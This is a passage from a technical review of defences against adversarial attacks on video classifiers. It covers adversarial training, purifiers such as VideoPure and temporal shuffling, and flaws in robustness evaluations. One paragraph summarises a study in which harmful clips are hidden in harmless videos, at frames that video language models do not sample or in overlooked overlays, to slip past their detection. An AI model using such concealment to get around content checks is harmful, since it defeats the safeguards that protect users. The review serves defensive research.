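| Video Swin Transformer | VFAT-WS | 61.65% | 46.15% | 115 |

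VFAT-WS was more robust than PGD training on both backbones and trained about three times as fast. Wang and colleagues report a speed-up of nearly 490 percent, but that is relative to OUDefend, not PGD training.

On the transformer, VFAT-WS was 1.8 points more accurate on clean videos than the undefended network. This doesn't show that robustness came without a loss of clean accuracy, because the difference is within the sampling error for about 910 test videos, and only VFAT-WS used the altered clips, which might have improved an ordinary network too. The undefended networks were also weak, with 51 to 60 percent accuracy on a dataset where Kinfu and Vidal's network reached 92.3 percent. It is safer to conclude that VFAT-WS avoided most of the 19.7-point loss that PGD training caused on the same backbone.

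On HMDB-51, the reported improvement is even larger, with 36.90 percent clean accuracy for 3D ResNet-18 compared with 15.72 percent after PGD training. But the PGD-trained network scored 26.42 percent under a PGD attack, more than on clean videos. An attacker can always leave a video unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. All three older training methods produced higher accuracy under attack than on clean videos on all three backbones, which casts doubt on the HMDB-51 comparison.

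### Other ways to reduce the loss

A larger network may recover some clean accuracy. In their 2026 study of mixtures of experts, Wang and colleagues also trained single 3D ResNets on PGD attacks. The larger one, which needs almost twice the computation, had 54.51 percent clean accuracy, and the smaller one had 49.89 percent. Their accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 was nearly the same, at 23.30 percent for the larger network and 22.75 percent for the smaller. J-TLAT, a different training method, almost matched the larger network's clean accuracy and was clearly more robust.

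Changing the loss function doesn't always help. *FrameShield* (2025), a study of detecting unusual events in video, replaced ordinary adversarial training with the TRADES loss. Performance on clean videos rose slightly, but robustness fell noticeably on every dataset.

A recent image result is more encouraging. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) adapts networks that identify where a photograph was taken. On one of them, its method reached a robust score of 47.3 percent while losing 4.6 points on clean images. Plain adversarial training had to lose 14.3 points on clean images to beat that robust score, but it eventually reached 56.1 percent, which the new method did not match.

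### Why the losses are hard to compare

The table lists the accuracy of networks trained on PGD attacks and tested on unaltered UCF101 videos. The last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the undefended network's accuracy.

| Study | Backbone | Undefended | After PGD training | Loss (points) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Patel | 3D ResNeXt-101 | 89.0% | 78.6% | 10.4 | 12% |
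| Kinfu and Vidal, ε = 4 | 3D ResNeXt-101 | 92.3% | 70.1% | 22.2 | 24% |
| Kinfu and Vidal, ε = 8, step of 8 | 3D ResNeXt-101 | 92.3% | 64.1% | 28.2 | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 3D ResNet-18 | 51.1% | 42.5% | 8.6 | 17% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Video Swin Transformer | 59.9% | 40.2% | 19.7 | 33% |

The 3D ResNet-18 lost the fewest points, but it started from a lower clean accuracy, and its relative loss is larger than the one in Lo and Patel's study. Pretraining probably explains much of the difference in starting accuracy, since it roughly doubled the accuracy of Hara and colleagues' 3D ResNet-18.

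Even similar networks from the same group can differ in clean and robust accuracy. A 3D ResNet-18 with PGD training had 42.53 percent clean accuracy in the 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, while the smaller 3D ResNet in their 2026 study had 49.89 percent. Under AutoAttack at ε = 10/255, the 2025 network had 30.44 percent accuracy and the 2026 network had 19.45 percent. Combining the higher clean accuracy from one study with the higher robust accuracy from the other would describe a network that neither study produced.

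Input choices also matter. Plinskiy and colleagues list clip length, frame sampling, the interval between frames, resizing and the method for combining clips into one label. In their benchmark, the accuracy of undefended networks ranged from 47 to 87 percent on the same 100 videos. The benchmark includes ten defences but not adversarial training, so it doesn't yet provide a common measure of how much that training lowers clean accuracy.

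The simplest way to show how much clean accuracy a defence loses is to report results for an undefended version of the same network, trained and tested in the same way. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that papers on robust image networks rarely do this. The 2026 video study by Wang and colleagues also omits it from its main comparison. Bunzel looked up undefended counterparts for 184 robust image models, using a closely related architecture where no exact match was available. At the same attack budget, the average loss in clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. On ImageNet, at half that budget, the average loss was 8.5 points.

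These figures suggest that losses of around 20 points on UCF101 may not be specific to video. UCF101 has about as many classes as CIFAR-100 but only about 94 training videos per class, while CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class.

### Attacked examples as augmentation

Attacked clips can also improve clean accuracy if they are added to ordinary training rather than replacing it. Duan, Fan and colleagues noticed that video networks often rely on a few frames (*Improve Video Representation with Temporal Adversarial Augmentation*, 2023). They designed an attack that, instead of trying to change the label, shifts the network's attention towards frames it previously gave little weight.

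They fine-tuned trained networks for 15 more passes through the data, giving clean clips a weight of 0.7 in the loss and attacked clips 0.3. As in MultiBN, the two kinds of clip had separate normalisation layers. After training, the researchers discarded the layers for attacked clips, so the finished network needed no extra computation.

Clean accuracy rose in all 15 comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. These covered several networks and three datasets in which the order of events matters, such as videos of different dives. The details of training made a difference. For the video network TSM, Duan and colleagues found the following on Something-Something V1, a dataset of everyday actions with objects:

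| Training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% |
| Attacked clips from the start, ordinary attack | 44.5% |
| Fine-tuning, ordinary attack | 46.1% |
| Fine-tuning, attention-shifting attack | 46.9% |
| MixUp (blends pairs of clips) | 46.3% |

MixUp alone added 0.7 points, so much of the gain is available from simpler augmentation. The best result came from attacks with a budget of 64/255, eight times the budget that lowered the clean accuracy of Kinfu and Vidal's network by about 20 points or more. Using a single attack step, giving clean clips most of the weight and using separate normalisation probably all helped to prevent such a loss.

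The resulting networks were also slightly more robust to random noise, blur and simulated snow. Duan and colleagues didn't test them against adversarial attacks, and a network that uses the normalisation layers for clean clips may have gained little protection against such attacks.

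## Is it better to clean the video before it reaches the classifier?

Purification means cleaning a video before it reaches the classifier. Its published accuracies are often much higher than those of denoising blocks or adversarial training, but most were measured against attacks that didn't account for the cleaning step. When later researchers attacked the purifier and classifier together, accuracy sometimes collapsed.

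A purifier P takes a clip X and passes a cleaned version to an unchanged classifier F, so the output is F(P(X)). One purifier can serve many classifiers. It also adds no layers to the classifier. Added layers could disturb the pretrained weights, which may be what went wrong with the denoising blocks. But the purifier has to process every video, attacked or not, and may remove details the classifier needs.

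Like a denoising block, a purifier can process each frame separately or all the frames in a clip together. Frame-by-frame purification can use existing image methods, but it can't use neighbouring frames to tell noise from content. It may also introduce small differences between neighbouring frames, which the classifier could process as movement.

### What the attacker knows

*VideoPure* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests purifiers against black-box, gray-box and adaptive attackers. A gray-box attacker knows everything about the classifier F but nothing about the purifier P. An adaptive attacker knows both and attacks F(P(X)) as if it were one network.

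An adaptive attacker needs gradients through the purifier, which may round values or take too much memory to differentiate. A common workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attack runs the real purifier forwards but computes gradients as if its output equalled its input. If the purifier changes a red value from 120 to 118, the attack computes the classifier's gradient at 118 and uses it to change the original 120. Against purifiers that use randomness, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs.

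An adaptive attacker can always reuse a perturbation from a gray-box attack. If a defence scores higher against the adaptive attack than against the gray-box one, the adaptive attack has not worked properly, and its result overstates the defence's robustness.

### Cleaning each frame separately

Simple image filters give almost no protection. Jiang and colleagues tried JPEG compression and wavelet denoising, which removes fine detail, against gray-box PGD at ε = 4/255. Accuracy was between 3.0 and 8.9 percent, about the same as with no defence. VCR-Bench evaluates other input transformations of this kind.

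SecVID, the defence that Song and colleagues proposed, compresses each frame and rebuilds it in three steps:

1. A convolutional network converts the frame into a sparse representation, with four times as many channels but most values near zero.
2. A clustering method called K-means replaces each vector in this representation with the nearest of 1,024 stored vectors.
3. A second network rebuilds the frame.

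The second step can erase small changes. If the stored values were 0.2 and 0.8, an attack that moved a value from 0.25 to 0.30 would have no effect, because both round to 0.2. But moving a value from 0.49 to 0.51 would change the result from 0.2 to 0.8, so rounding can also magnify a well-chosen perturbation.

SecVID trains only on clean videos. It processes each frame separately, but during training an optical-flow loss penalises unnatural transitions between the rebuilt frames. Adding this loss raised the average share of attacked videos that SecVID restored to the right label by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the classifier and dataset. The largest gain is doubtful because it includes a score of 100 percent that the main results list as 83.0. Even so, a frame-by-frame purifier seems to benefit from training on how frames change over time.

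Across 20 combinations of attack, classifier and dataset, SecVID restored the correct label for 79 to 100 percent of attacked videos. Adversarial training reached 38 to 65 percent, and DiffPure, an image purifier applied to each frame, reached 54 to 71 percent. SecVID reduced I3D's clean accuracy on UCF101 from 87.6 to 85.2 percent and C3D's from 78.3 to 73.7 percent. Classification with SecVID took 1.7 to 4.4 times as long as without a defence.

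All five attacks in that comparison were black-box attacks. Song and colleagues also describe an adaptive test, in which SecVID restored 72.0 to 89.3 percent of videos, but the attack only added a square of random noise covering 5 percent of each frame. It didn't use gradients through SecVID, although BPDA could have approximated them. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 64/255 also made little difference on UCF101, whereas an attack optimised against SecVID should have become much more damaging.

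### Using the order of the frames

Some defences work across several frames, so they can't be applied to one frame at a time. The simplest is temporal shuffling, which moves frames without changing any pixels. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replace each short group of frames with a randomly chosen group from nearby. For example, frames 14 to 16 of the original might become frames 10 to 12 of the new video. The classifier labels several shuffled versions, usually ten, and the defence combines the results.

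Hwang and colleagues found that attacks depend on frame order more than classifiers do. On 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that I3D classified correctly, it still reached 69.1 percent accuracy when a single frame was repeated to fill the clip. A 30-step attack at ε = 4/255 reduced accuracy on the original videos to 0.3 percent. But when one attacked frame was repeated to fill the clip, accuracy was 61.1 percent, so each frame's perturbation worked mainly at its own position.

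Under the gray-box attack, shuffling raised I3D's accuracy from 0.3 to 94.1 percent and SlowFast's from 2.3 to 89.1 percent. X3D, a smaller network on which perturbations also work at neighbouring positions, reached only 37.6 percent. Clean accuracy was between 88 and 98 percent.

The strongest attack Hwang and colleagues tried was EOT, which left I3D with 97.6 percent accuracy, more than the gray-box attack did. They suggest EOT has too many orders to cover. Their settings for I3D allow about 420,000 shuffles of a 32-frame clip, but an attacker can estimate the average gradient from a small sample. Jiang and colleagues later used 20 samples and combined EOT with BPDA. For SlowFast on Kinetics-400 at the same budget, accuracy under EOT was 94.8 percent in the first study and 3.0 percent in the second. Accuracy with shuffling was between 2 and 13 percent in all of the second study's adaptive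 tests.

An attacker doesn't even need to know about the shuffling. Jiang and colleagues also used TT, an attack that combines gradients from several reorderings of the video, which reduced accuracy to between 4 and 13 percent. Shuffling also doesn't change a perturbation that is the same in every frame, such as FeatureFool's. Hwang and colleagues found that such a perturbation reduced the accuracy of an undefended I3D to 17.9 percent.

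A second approach uses motion. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Video Perception by Seeing Motion*, noticed that attacks meant to change a video's predicted label also disrupt a network's estimate of optical flow. Shifting each frame's pixels according to the estimated flow gives a good copy of the previous frame in a clean video, but a distorted one in an attacked video. According to their project page, the defence adjusts the input until the flow matches the frames again, then classifies the result. It needs no labels or adversarial training.

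Zhang and colleagues report that this defence improved robustness on UCF101 and HMDB-51 and still worked against an adaptive attacker. A perturbation that moves with the objects in the video remains a concern. It would keep the flow and the frames consistent, so the defence would be unlikely to remove it.

### A generator trained on attacked clips

Neither shuffling nor flow gives the purifier an example of what the clean video should look like. In 3D APE-GAN, Kinfu and Vidal train a generator G on pairs of attacked and clean clips. A second network, the discriminator D, tries to tell real clips from the generator's output. In simplified form, training solves

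$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_1 \|G(X+\delta)-X\|^2 + \gamma_2\big(\log D(X) - \log D(G(X+\delta))\big)\big].$$

The first term rewards the generator for matching the clean clip, and the second for producing a clip that the discriminator classifies as real. An ordinary classifier then labels the generated clip. Generative adversarial training also trains the classifier, together with the generator, on attacked clips.

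| Defence on UCF101 | Clean | PGD, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 8 | PGD, ε = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% |
| Adversarial training, rising budget | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% |
| 3D APE-GAN | 81.6% | 69.7% | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| Generative adversarial training | 81.1% | 72.6% | 63.8% | 56.6% |

Both generator defences appear to be twice as robust as the best adversarial training, with about 20 points more clean accuracy. But they were tested only against a gray-box attacker, while the adversarially trained classifier faced an attacker with full knowledge of it. Kinfu and Vidal state that the generator is a preprocessing step and "is not being attacked". The attacks in their training formula do pass through the generator, so they could have used the same procedure for a harder test.

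A smaller test on 100 videos gives another reason for caution. Generative adversarial training reached 79.3 percent accuracy on clean videos but 81.9 to 86.6 percent under four of the five attacks, probably because the attacked videos resembled its training data more than the clean ones did. Kinfu and Vidal also report no results for a frame-by-frame generator, so their test doesn't show whether processing frames together helped.

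### How VideoPure works

VideoPure uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Diffusion models can generate pictures or videos by starting from pure noise and removing it in many steps. For purification, the model starts from the attacked video with some noise added:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $z_0$ represents the video, ε is random noise rather than an attack budget, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.9$, a perturbation of 0.05 shrinks to 0.047, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise masks the perturbation, and the model then removes both. Too much noise would also destroy the video's content.

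DiffPure cleans images before they reach the classifier. VideoPure does the same for video using ModelScope, a text-to-video diffusion model that denoises all frames of a clip together. ModelScope first encodes the clip into a smaller representation, which reduces 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels from about 4.8 million numbers to about 100,000. VideoPure then takes three steps, and needs no training of its own.

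**Temporal inversion.** Instead of adding random noise, VideoPure runs the denoising process in reverse and adds the noise that the model predicts. Ordinary inversion preserves the video so well that it also restores the perturbation. VideoPure therefore takes the noise $\epsilon_1$ predicted for the first frame and uses it for every frame:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\frac{z_{t-1}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_1.$$

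The fraction estimates the noise-free video, and the rest of the formula adds noise at the next level. VideoPure repeats this six times. Because the model later predicts separate noise for each frame, denoising doesn't exactly undo the inversion. The video keeps its main structure but loses fine details, including much of the perturbation.

**Guided denoising.** At each of the six denoising steps, the model estimates the clean video $z_0^*$, and VideoPure adjusts it to reduce a weighted sum of two losses:

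$$L_{\text{spa}} = -\|z_0 - z_0^*\|_2, \qquad L_{\text{temp}} = \sum_i \|\mathrm{Warp}(z_0^*(i+1), O(i)) - z_0^*(i)\|_1.$$

The spatial loss pushes the estimate away from the attacked input. The temporal loss uses the optical flow O(i) to align each frame with the previous one and penalises any mismatch, much like the defence by Zhang and colleagues.

The process gives seven estimates of the clean video, one from each denoising step and one from the end. The classifier labels all seven, and the most common label becomes the final prediction.

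Jiang and colleagues tested the steps on a ResNet-50 with non-local blocks, using one video from each of UCF101's 101 classes. They chose videos that the undefended network classified correctly.

| Steps used | Clean | Gray-box PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inversion | 98.0% | 36.6% | 13.9% |
| Temporal inversion | 97.0% | 94.1% | 39.6% |
| Temporal inversion and voting | 97.0% | 95.1% | 69.3% |
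| Temporal inversion and guidance | 89.1% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| All three | 96.0% | 94.1% | 100% |

### Joint against frame-by-frame diffusion

The most direct evidence on joint purification comes from running DiffPure with three diffusion models. Two were image models, which cleaned each frame separately, and the third was ModelScope, a video model. Each ran with either many small random steps (DDPM) or a few larger ones (DDIM).

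| Diffusion model | Steps | Clean | Gray-box PGD | Adaptive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, frame by frame | DDPM | 49.5% | 30.7% | 22.8% |
| Stable Diffusion, frame by frame | DDIM | 63.4% | 49.5% | 35.6% |
| Guided Diffusion, frame by frame | DDPM | 86.1% | 80.2% | 31.7% |
| Guided Diffusion, frame by frame | DDIM | 92.1% | 68.3% | 16.8% |
| ModelScope, joint | DDPM | 94.1% | 88.2% | 72.3% |
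| ModelScope, joint | DDIM | 96.0% | 85.1% | 41.6% |

Joint processing did better in every column. With DDPM, its advantage over the better image model was 8 points both on clean videos and under the gray-box attack, which is within the sampling error for 101 videos. Under the adaptive attack, the advantage was about 41 points, far too large to be due to chance. The models differ in more than their use of time, since Guided Diffusion works on pixels and ModelScope on a compressed representation. But Stable Diffusion also uses a compressed representation and did much worse than ModelScope.

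This supports processing frames jointly more strongly than the denoising block results did, since the 3D and frame-by-frame blocks differed by little more than a point. One likely reason is that a video diffusion model has already learned from many videos how frames fit together, whereas a new denoising block has to learn from a small training set how to use other frames.

The explicit flow loss contributed little. Removing it made no difference under PGD. Under TT, which disrupts temporal information, keeping it raised gray-box accuracy from 51.4 to 55.4 percent, a difference of four videos, but lowered adaptive accuracy from 82.2 to 80.2 percent, a difference of two videos.

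### Can VideoPure withstand an adaptive attack?

The full tests used two classifiers and about 100 videos from each of two datasets. The non-local network is the ResNet-50 from the tests above. DiffAttack is an adaptive attack that computes more accurate gradients through a diffusion model by working in segments.

| Attack on VideoPure, ε = 4/255 | Non-local, UCF101 | SlowFast, UCF101 | Non-local, Kinetics | SlowFast, Kinetics |
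|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 98.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| PGD, gray-box | 94.1% | 75.2% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| TT, gray-box | 55.4% | 68.3% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| PGD with BPDA | 100% | 90.1% | 98.0% | 91.0% |
| TT with BPDA | 80.2% | 85.1% | 73.0% | 82.0% |
| EOT with BPDA | 97.0% | 91.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| PGD with DiffAttack | 89.1% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 71.0% |

For both PGD and TT, in all four columns, VideoPure did better against the attacker who used BPDA than against the gray-box attacker, who knew nothing about the defence. The BPDA results therefore can't be good estimates of its robustness. Accuracy under adaptive PGD also didn't fall when the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. It stayed at 100 percent for the non-local network on UCF101, while gray-box accuracy fell from 94.1 to 73.3 percent.

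The guidance step may mislead the attack more than it cleans the video. When Jiang and colleagues added guidance to temporal inversion, accuracy fell by 9 points under gray-box attacks but rose by 59 under adaptive attacks. They say guidance and voting are meant to make gradients hard to estimate and trap the attack in a local optimum. An attacker with a better approximation might still succeed, as happened with temporal shuffling.

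A safer estimate takes the lowest accuracy in each column, which gives 55.4, 63.4, 61.0 and 66.0 percent for VideoPure and 39.6, 52.5, 54.0 and 44.0 percent for DiffPure with ModelScope and DDPM. VideoPure still leads by 7 to 22 points, but these accuracies are also upper bounds. Jiang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on 30 videos, and VideoPure classified 22 correctly, compared with 8 for DiffPure and 1 for temporal shuffling. One part of AutoAttack took 10.3 hours for a single video, which helps explain the small sample.

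The purifiers performed more similarly under the black-box attack. Jiang and colleagues computed perturbations on one classifier and applied them to the other, with a budget of 16/255. Average accuracy was 32.3 percent without a defence, 48.7 percent with DiffPure using ModelScope and 50.8 percent with VideoPure. The test didn't include image diffusion models.

On one graphics card, VideoPure took 8.5 seconds per clip, while DiffPure took 37.8 seconds with DDPM and 3.0 seconds with DDIM. All three used ModelScope. A clip of 32 consecutive frames lasts about a second, so one such card could not keep up with a live stream.

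### Rebuilding a partly erased clip

A newer purifier destroys more of the attacked video before rebuilding it. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FMVP*, argue that a network trained to turn attacked videos directly into clean ones can be lazy, because the two are so similar that copying the input already gives a small error. During training, FMVP therefore replaces 40 to 80 percent of the clip's values with random noise. A network then learns the direction from this damaged clip $x_0$ to the clean clip $x_1$, a method called flow matching:

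$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad \frac{dx_t}{dt} = x_1 - x_0.$$

If noise has changed a value from 0.3 to −0.5, the network should predict a correction of 0.8. Four equal steps would each add 0.2. An extra loss weights coarse shapes more heavily than fine detail, where the researchers expect most of the perturbation to be.

Tang and colleagues report accuracy with FMVP above 87 percent under PGD and above 89 percent under CW, an attack that searches for very small perturbations. They trained some versions of FMVP on PGD or CW examples, the same types of attack used in these tests, and another only with random noise. FMVP also did better than the other purifiers under DiffHammer, an adaptive attack, but that comparison didn't include VideoPure or a frame-by-frame version of FMVP.

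### When the frames are far apart

Joint purification works only if the purifier receives frames that are close together in time. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, applied ten image defences and VideoPure to five language models that accept video. The attacks hid a harmful clip in a harmless video instead of adding small perturbations, placing the clip either where the model was unlikely to sample it or in an overlay that the model overlooked. Among videos whose harmful content the undefended models had missed, the models detected it in 3.4 percent with VideoPure and in an average of 4.2 percent with the image defences. Zhu and colleagues explain that the models sample only 32 frames from the whole video, so neighbouring frames in VideoPure's input may be seconds apart and the estimated flow between them doesn't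 describe real movement. The low scores are weak evidence about resistance to ordinary perturbations, since no purifier can restore a frame that the model never sampled. But the same gaps would arise with any classifier that samples sparsely, including temporal segment networks. Purifying the video before sampling would keep neighbouring frames together, but the purifier would have to process many frames that the classifier never uses.

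## How should the robustness of a video classifier be measured?

Robust accuracy depends on the attack as much as on the classifier, as the conflicting results for temporal shuffling showed. An attack may miss perturbations that would fool the classifier, so measuring robustness mostly means trying hard to break the defence.

### How a weak attack makes a defence look strong

An attack may take too few steps, or steps that are too small, to use its full perturbation budget. Starting from an unaltered clip, K steps of size α can change a pixel value by at most Kα, so five steps of 1 level can't use up a budget of 8 levels. The L2 attack in the denoising study by Lo and colleagues also couldn't use its full budget.

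Steps can also be too large. Kinfu and Vidal measured how much damage PGD did to a 3D ResNeXt-101 on UCF101 with budgets from 1 to 12 levels, and found that the best step size grew in a straight line with the budget:

$$\hat\alpha \approx 0.2\,(\epsilon + 1).$$

For ε = 8, the best step size is 0.2 × (8 + 1) = 1.8 pixel levels. The formula only works on the 0 to 255 scale. Entering the same budget as 8/255 would give a step of about 0.21 on the 0 to 1 scale, which is about 53 levels.

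PGD becomes very crude once its step size α reaches 2ε, because every step then moves a value all the way to one edge of the permitted range, so the attack can only try the two extremes. Kinfu and Vidal found that the loss no longer depended on the step size beyond this point.

The formula also gives a minimum number of steps, because the budget divided by the best step is 5ε/(ε + 1), which is always less than 5. Five steps are therefore enough to reach the edge from the original value, but crossing from one edge to the other can take ten. Lo and colleagues used the recommended step of 1 at ε = 4, but with only five steps. If a value moved to +4 in the first four steps and the gradient then changed sign, the last step could bring it back only to +3.

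Kinfu and Vidal tested one network on one dataset, so the formula is only a starting point for tuning. The best step size may also differ between frames. In their 2026 study of mixtures of experts, Wang and colleagues adjusted PGD's step size separately for each frame, which lowered a mixture's accuracy from 22.09 to 18.79 percent at ε = 8/255.

Even a well-tuned PGD attack fails if the gradient is useless. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 8. Raising a value from 120 to 121 does not change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero, even though 125 would round to 128. The network is still vulnerable, but PGD has no direction to follow. This is called a masked or obfuscated gradient.

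Large class scores can have the same effect. Suppose the correct class leads by 2 points, and a defence multiplies all scores by 100. The predicted labels stay the same, but the lead is now 200, and the network gives the wrong classes a probability of about $e^{-200}$. At the usual 32-bit precision this rounds to zero, so the gradient of the loss also becomes zero.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine image defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and the other partly, using workarounds such as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

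Randomness in a defence causes a related problem, because a gradient from one random run may not work on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) helps only if it averages gradients over enough runs. When Hwang and colleagues tested temporal shuffling, EOT reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 100 to 5.5 percent, so the attack itself worked, but it hardly affected the network that used shuffling.

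A randomised defence also makes it harder to decide what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a classifier with such a defence labels an attacked video correctly 90 percent of the time. A single test would probably count that video as robust, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65 percent chance of getting it mislabelled at least once.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, reduces the risk of poor settings by running four attacks in turn:

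- **APGD with the usual loss.** This version of PGD starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when progress stalls.
- **APGD with a loss that ignores scale.** It works even if a defence has inflated the class scores.
- **FAB.** It looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, instead of the most damaging one within a budget.
- **Square Attack.** It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it.

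In its basic form, the loss in the second attack is

$$L = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the scores are 6, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives −200/500, which is also −0.4.

A video counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. This is stricter than averaging their results, because two attacks that each succeed on half of the videos could together succeed on all of them. The automatic step size is also convenient for video, because at ε = 8 it starts at 16 levels and falls to 2 after three halvings, close to the 1.8 that Kinfu and Vidal recommend.

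AutoAttack is the same for every defence, so it may miss a weakness that only one design has. An adaptive attack is designed around how a particular defence works and targets the part on which it depends. For example, under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, a mixture of experts trained with Kinfu and Vidal's adaptive budgets classified 22.20 percent of videos correctly, compared with 21.43 percent for a mixture with ordinary adversarial training. Under a joint attack on the router and the whole model, accuracy fell to zero for the first mixture and 6.15 percent for the second.

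### Checking published results

Some errors in an evaluation are visible from the results alone. Three checks follow from what an attacker is allowed to do:

1. Accuracy under attack can't exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the video unchanged.
2. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does.
3. A stronger attack shouldn't leave higher accuracy than a weaker one with the same budget.

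The first two rules hold exactly for the best possible attack on any fixed set of videos, so sampling error cannot explain a violation if all the tests use the same videos. Results from a real attack can violate the rules if the attack fails to find good perturbations.

As mentioned earlier, several results in the 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues fail the first check. These are for 3D ResNet-18 on HMDB-51:

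| Training | Clean | PGD, ε = 10/255 | AutoAttack, ε = 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.93% | 7.09% | 3.10% |
| PGD | 15.72% | 26.42% | 11.81% |
| OUDefend | 20.81% | 25.83% | 13.43% |
| Adaptive budget | 18.08% | 27.44% | 11.68% |
| VFAT-WS | 36.90% | 31.59% | 29.15% |

If the test set has 1,355 videos, as the percentages suggest, the PGD-trained network classified 213 correctly without an attack and 358 with one. At least 145 videos must have been misclassified without the attack but classified correctly under it. Among the PGD results, the largest increase is for OUDefend on the pre-activation ResNet, from 11.07 percent clean accuracy to 27.60 percent under attack. The problem occurs on UCF101 as well as HMDB-51. The PGD-trained Video Swin Transformer had 40.22 percent clean accuracy on UCF101 but 49.45 percent under a border attack.

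Kinfu and Vidal's generative adversarial training fails the same check. Its accuracy rises from 79.3 percent on clean videos to 86.6 percent under the border attack, averaged over three settings.

This could have several causes. A network that trains only on attacked clips may collect normalisation statistics that don't suit clean ones. The attack also uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, so the perturbation may contain a pattern that reveals the label, which the network could learn to recognise during training. Or the clean and attacked tests may have sampled or scaled the frames differently. The published results don't show which of these happened, if any.

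A simple remedy is to count a video as robust only if the network labels it correctly both with and without the attack. AutoAttack's standard code does this by attacking only the videos the network labels correctly without the attack. That may be why the AutoAttack column passes the check and the PGD column does not.

The second check looks at how accuracy changes with the budget. These results are for the PGD-trained 3D ResNet-18 on UCF101:

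| Attack | ε = 10/255 | 12/255 | 14/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 39.78% | 39.56% | 38.79% | 38.24% |
| AutoAttack | 30.44% | 28.24% | 26.48% | 24.51% |

Accuracy falls by only 1.5 points under PGD, compared with 5.9 under AutoAttack. The larger budgets contain many more damaging perturbations, but PGD isn't finding them. Its steps may have been too few or too small to use the larger budgets, or adversarial training may have made the gradients less informative. Wang and colleagues give no step size or number of steps for their test attacks, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. The same PGD attack left the undefended network with only 1.2 percent accuracy at ε = 10/255, but that network may fail under perturbations much smaller than the budget allows.

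The accuracy of Kinfu and Vidal's 3D APE-GAN, whose generator they did not attack, also barely changed when the budget rose from 12 to 15 levels. It fell from 54.6 to 54.1 percent, while the accuracy of their best adversarially trained classifier fell from 21.0 to 17.2 percent.

Running the attack with a very large budget is a further check that it works. An attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 128 levels can turn every video the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then be more accurate than one that always guesses the same class. If the measured accuracy stays well above that, the attack is broken.

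The 2026 study of mixtures fails the third check in places. It compares PGD and AutoAttack for seven training methods at four budgets, and AutoAttack left higher accuracy than PGD in 8 of the 28 comparisons. All eight involve the mixtures trained with ordinary adversarial training or OUDefend. The largest gap was for the OUDefend mixture at ε = 14/255, where accuracy was 9.12 percent under PGD and 15.60 percent under AutoAttack, a difference of about 59 of the 910 videos.

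The cause is uncertain here too. Scores can jump when the router switches from one expert to another, which might disrupt AutoAttack's automatic step size. The researchers could also have shortened AutoAttack to save computation, or the two tests could have differed in some other setting. Whatever the cause, the lower of the two numbers is the better estimate. It would be better still to count the videos that each network classified correctly under every attack.

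### What VCR-Bench measures

Many of these inconsistencies are hard to trace because every group writes its own tests. VCR-Bench, a 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, combines 30 models, 14 attacks and 10 defences in one open-source framework. Its published results cover 19 models, seven attacks and six defences, tested on 100 randomly chosen videos from Kinetics-400. White-box attacks run for 20 steps with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

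The table shows some of the results for undefended models, averaged over the attacks.

| Model | Clean | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAdaFormer | 79.96% | 49.50% | 40.38% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 84.12% | 66.02% | 28.59% |
| TSM | 63.09% | 54.91% | 28.45% |
| TSM with non-local blocks | 62.64% | 64.22% | 22.41% |
| R(2+1)D | 46.96% | 76.92% | 10.84% |

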